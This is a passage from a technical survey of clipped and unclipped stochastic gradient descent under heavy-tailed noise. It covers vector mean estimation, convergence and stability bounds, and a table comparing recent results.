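The fluctuation needs a new argument, because the error of an average can now point in any direction. Bernstein's inequality covers one direction, and a union bound over directions would make the width depend on the dimension. Whitehouse and colleagues instead follow the length of the running sum of errors. In Euclidean space, adding a step whose mean is zero raises the expected squared length by exactly the step's own expected squared length, in any dimension. They turn this into an exponential bound on the length. Clipping n − k observations at distance B from a pilot estimate with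 error at most r gives the width

C·(v + r^(1+ε))/B^ε + B·ln(2/δ₁)/(n − k),

where v now bounds the central moment of the vector's length. C is still 2.10 at ε = 0.5, whether the vector has one coordinate or a million. With v = 1, 10,000 observations, a negligible pilot error and δ₁ = 0.01, the best B gives 0.25. The result extends to other norms that are smooth enough, with an extra factor that depends on the norm.

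The dimension can still enter through v. A vector of 100 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, has an expected squared length of 100 around its mean. The logarithm also multiplies all of v, although a rare deviation in one direction depends only on the spread in that direction. For finite variance, an estimator by Lugosi and Mendelson separates the two and has an error of order

√(total variance/n) + √(largest variance in one direction · L/n).

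In this example, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.12, ignoring constant factors. It would be 0.21 if L multiplied the total variance.

Vectors have no ordinary median, so the pilot changes too. Minsker's geometric median of means is the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. According to the error bounds that Whitehouse and colleagues give, at ε = 0.5 it is a better pilot than the plain average only when its failure probability is below about 0.0016.

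Clipped SGD usually needs no pilot. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees*, show that if the true mean gradient has norm at most B/2, clipping around zero has a bias of at most 0.54·v/B^ε at ε = 0.5. The bound uses the central moment v because zero is a good enough centre when the mean gradient is this small.

### Rates for clipped SGD

A convergence rate for SGD bounds the excess risk when every step uses a fresh example from the distribution, because SGD then minimises the risk. If the steps reuse a fixed dataset, SGD minimises the empirical risk, and the same theorem bounds only the training error.

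Suppose the risk F is convex and the weights w_t stay within distance D of the best weights w*. Convexity gives

F(w_t) − F(w*) ≤ ⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w*⟩,

where the brackets denote the inner product. Replace the true gradient ∇F(w_t) with the clipped one and average over T steps. The standard analysis of gradient descent, with the best step size, bounds the part with clipped gradients by D·√(u·B^(1−ε)/T). What remains is at most D times the bias plus D times the fluctuation. So the excess risk of the averaged weights is roughly D times the width of a clipped mean of T observations.

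Liu (2025), in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proves a rate of this kind for risks that may have kinks. For one weight and large T, his clipping level is (vT/ln(3/δ))^(1/(1+ε)), essentially the balanced level for scalar truncation. The main term of the error is of order

D·v^(1/(1+ε))·( ln(3/δ)/T )^(ε/(1+ε)).

The best earlier result had the full logarithm outside the power, which makes the bound about six times larger at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001.

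With many weights, the rate depends on both the total noise and the noise in a single direction. Let σ and s be the corresponding scales, meaning bounds on the moments of order 1+ε to the power 1/(1+ε). Liu calls the ratio d = σ²/s² the generalised effective dimension. With q = ε/(1+ε) and ℓ = ln(3/δ), the leading term of his upper bound is

D·s·( d^q + d^(q/2)·ℓ^q )/T^q,

but his lower bound has ℓ^q without the factor d^(q/2).

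Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in October in *Sharp High-Probability Statistical Rates for Heavy-Tailed Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*. They prove an upper bound of order D·s·(d^q + ℓ^q)/T^q and a matching lower bound for every algorithm that makes T gradient calls, when the heavy-tailed term dominates and there are at least d weights. For strongly convex problems, which curve upward at least as fast as a fixed parabola, the error is of order (s·(d^q + ℓ^q)/T^q)². Nearly all of the research was done by Colombo, their laboratory's automated research system, running GPT-5.6 Sol.

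Their algorithm rejects some gradients instead of clipping them and maintains a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The result settles how much data the problem needs, but the mixture can be exponentially large in the number of weights, so the algorithm isn't a practical replacement for clipped SGD. The gain is also small at ordinary confidence levels. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Liu's expression is at most 1.33 times theirs for any d, ignoring constants.

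Nekrasova and colleagues study smooth convex problems and replace the moment assumption with a tail bound, P(‖noise‖ > t) ≤ (σ/t)^α. For a tail index of α = 1.75, the moment of order 1.75 is infinite, but their error shrinks like T^(−0.43), compared with T^(−0.33) for a moment assumption at ε = 0.5. A tail bound also helps in the scalar problem. With 10,000 draws of the Pareto loss and δ = 0.01, the bound P(X > t) ≤ t^(−1.75) and clipping at 100 give a width of 0.19, while clipping with the best moment order gives 0.50.

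A clipping level B that stays fixed as the number of steps T grows leaves a permanent error. Suppose y is 168 with probability 0.00046 and otherwise 0, and we predict it with a single number w under the loss (w − y)²/2. The best w is the mean, 0.077. With B = 10, clipping changes the gradient at y = 168 from about −168 to −10, and SGD settles around 0.0046. Nekrasova and colleagues prove that such an error is unavoidable at a fixed level, and that a level proportional to T^(1/α) restores the rate up to logarithmic factors.

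Plain SGD, with a projection that keeps the weights in a fixed set, achieves the optimal sample complexity for the expected error without clipping when the noise has moments of order between 1 and 2 (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*). As with averages, the advantage of clipping is in the dependence on δ. Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, compare the two methods for moments of order 2 and above. In their bounds, clipping replaces a power of 1/δ with a logarithm. They also prove that clipping at any fixed level increases the long-run variance when the noise is Gaussian, and that it can shift the limit when the noise is lopsided.

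### Training on a fixed dataset

When SGD reuses a dataset, more data can make the optimisation harder. If the gradients have tail index 1.75, their variance within a dataset of N examples typically grows like N^0.14, so it nearly doubles when N increases from 10,000 to a million. *From Optimization to Generalization under Heavy-Tailed Data*, another ICML 2026 paper, proves that this can happen with plain SGD and that clipping prevents it. These results are about training error, and the paper bounds generalisation separately.

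Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, treat nonconvex problems, where the usual goal is a small gradient rather than a small risk. They bound the expected distance between the gradients of the risk and the empirical risk at the learned weights by

4β′ + C′·σ·n^(−ε/(1+ε)),

where β′ is the root mean square change in any example's gradient after one replacement. C′ is 2.38 at ε = 0.5, which makes the second term 0.11 for σ = 1 and n = 10,000. The proof clips the gradient noise at a level that the algorithm never uses, much as the proof for the plain average truncated values that stayed in the average.

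Clipping gradients during training controls β′ because each step of size η then moves the weights by at most ηB. After T steps, two runs from the same start are therefore at most 2ηBT apart. They differ only if they sample the replaced example, which happens with probability at most T/n. If gradients change at most Λ times as fast as the weights, β′ is at most 2Λ·ηBT·√(T/n).

This bound is loose. For example, 4β′ is 8 when Λ = 1, η = 0.01, B = 10, T = 100 and n = 10,000. Chen and colleagues take only about n^(1/3) steps to balance the terms. At ε = 0.5, the expected gradient of the risk then shrinks like n^(−1/15), so halving it requires about 33,000 times as much data.

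A single pass through the data gives a much better guarantee. *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD* analyses steps that use only the gradient's direction. When the problem parameters are known and each step uses fresh examples, the gradient shrinks like n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times the data. The stability bound is therefore useful mainly when an algorithm reuses its examples.

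### Heavy-tailed losses, gradients and added noise

Some algorithms deliberately add heavy-tailed noise to the weights. In *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Dang, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that this noise makes networks easier to compress. *Privacy of SGD under Gaussian or Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2024) uses it to protect the privacy of training data without clipping.

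Added noise is independent of the data, so it can cancel in a stability argument. For example, a learner can estimate a mean by repeatedly moving w a fixed fraction of the way towards the sample average and adding noise. If it runs with the same noise on two datasets of n examples that differ in only one, x or x′, the difference between the two values of w converges to (x − x′)/n, however heavy-tailed the noise is. But w can have infinite variance, which makes its expected squared loss infinite. Dang and colleagues therefore bound the expected gap for a surrogate loss that changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. For quadratic training losses, their bound is always larger with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next.

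| Work | What is heavy-tailed | What the theorem bounds | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | effect of one example on the loss, order at least 2 | gap between risk and empirical risk | high probability, power of 1/δ |
| Liu | gradients | excess risk with fresh examples, training error with reused ones | high probability, power of ln(1/δ) |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | gradients | the same, with matching lower bounds | high probability, power of ln(1/δ) |
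| Nekrasova and colleagues | gradients | the same, for smooth problems | high probability, logarithmic |
| Chen and colleagues | gradients | gap between the gradients of the risk and the empirical risk | in expectation |
| Dang and colleagues | noise added to the weights | gap for a surrogate loss | in expectation |

A bound for heavy-tailed losses does not transfer to heavy-tailed gradients, or vice versa. For example, suppose the loss is |y − wx|, capped at 1, where y is w*x plus a little noise and x is heavy-tailed. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk of any fixed w. But near w* the gradient is ±x, which is heavy-tailed, so SGD may need clipping. In the earlier example, the loss has no cap, x is bounded and y is heavy-tailed. The gradient is then bounded and SGD needs no clipping, but a two-sided interval for the final predictor's risk on test data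 still calls for truncation or another robust estimate.
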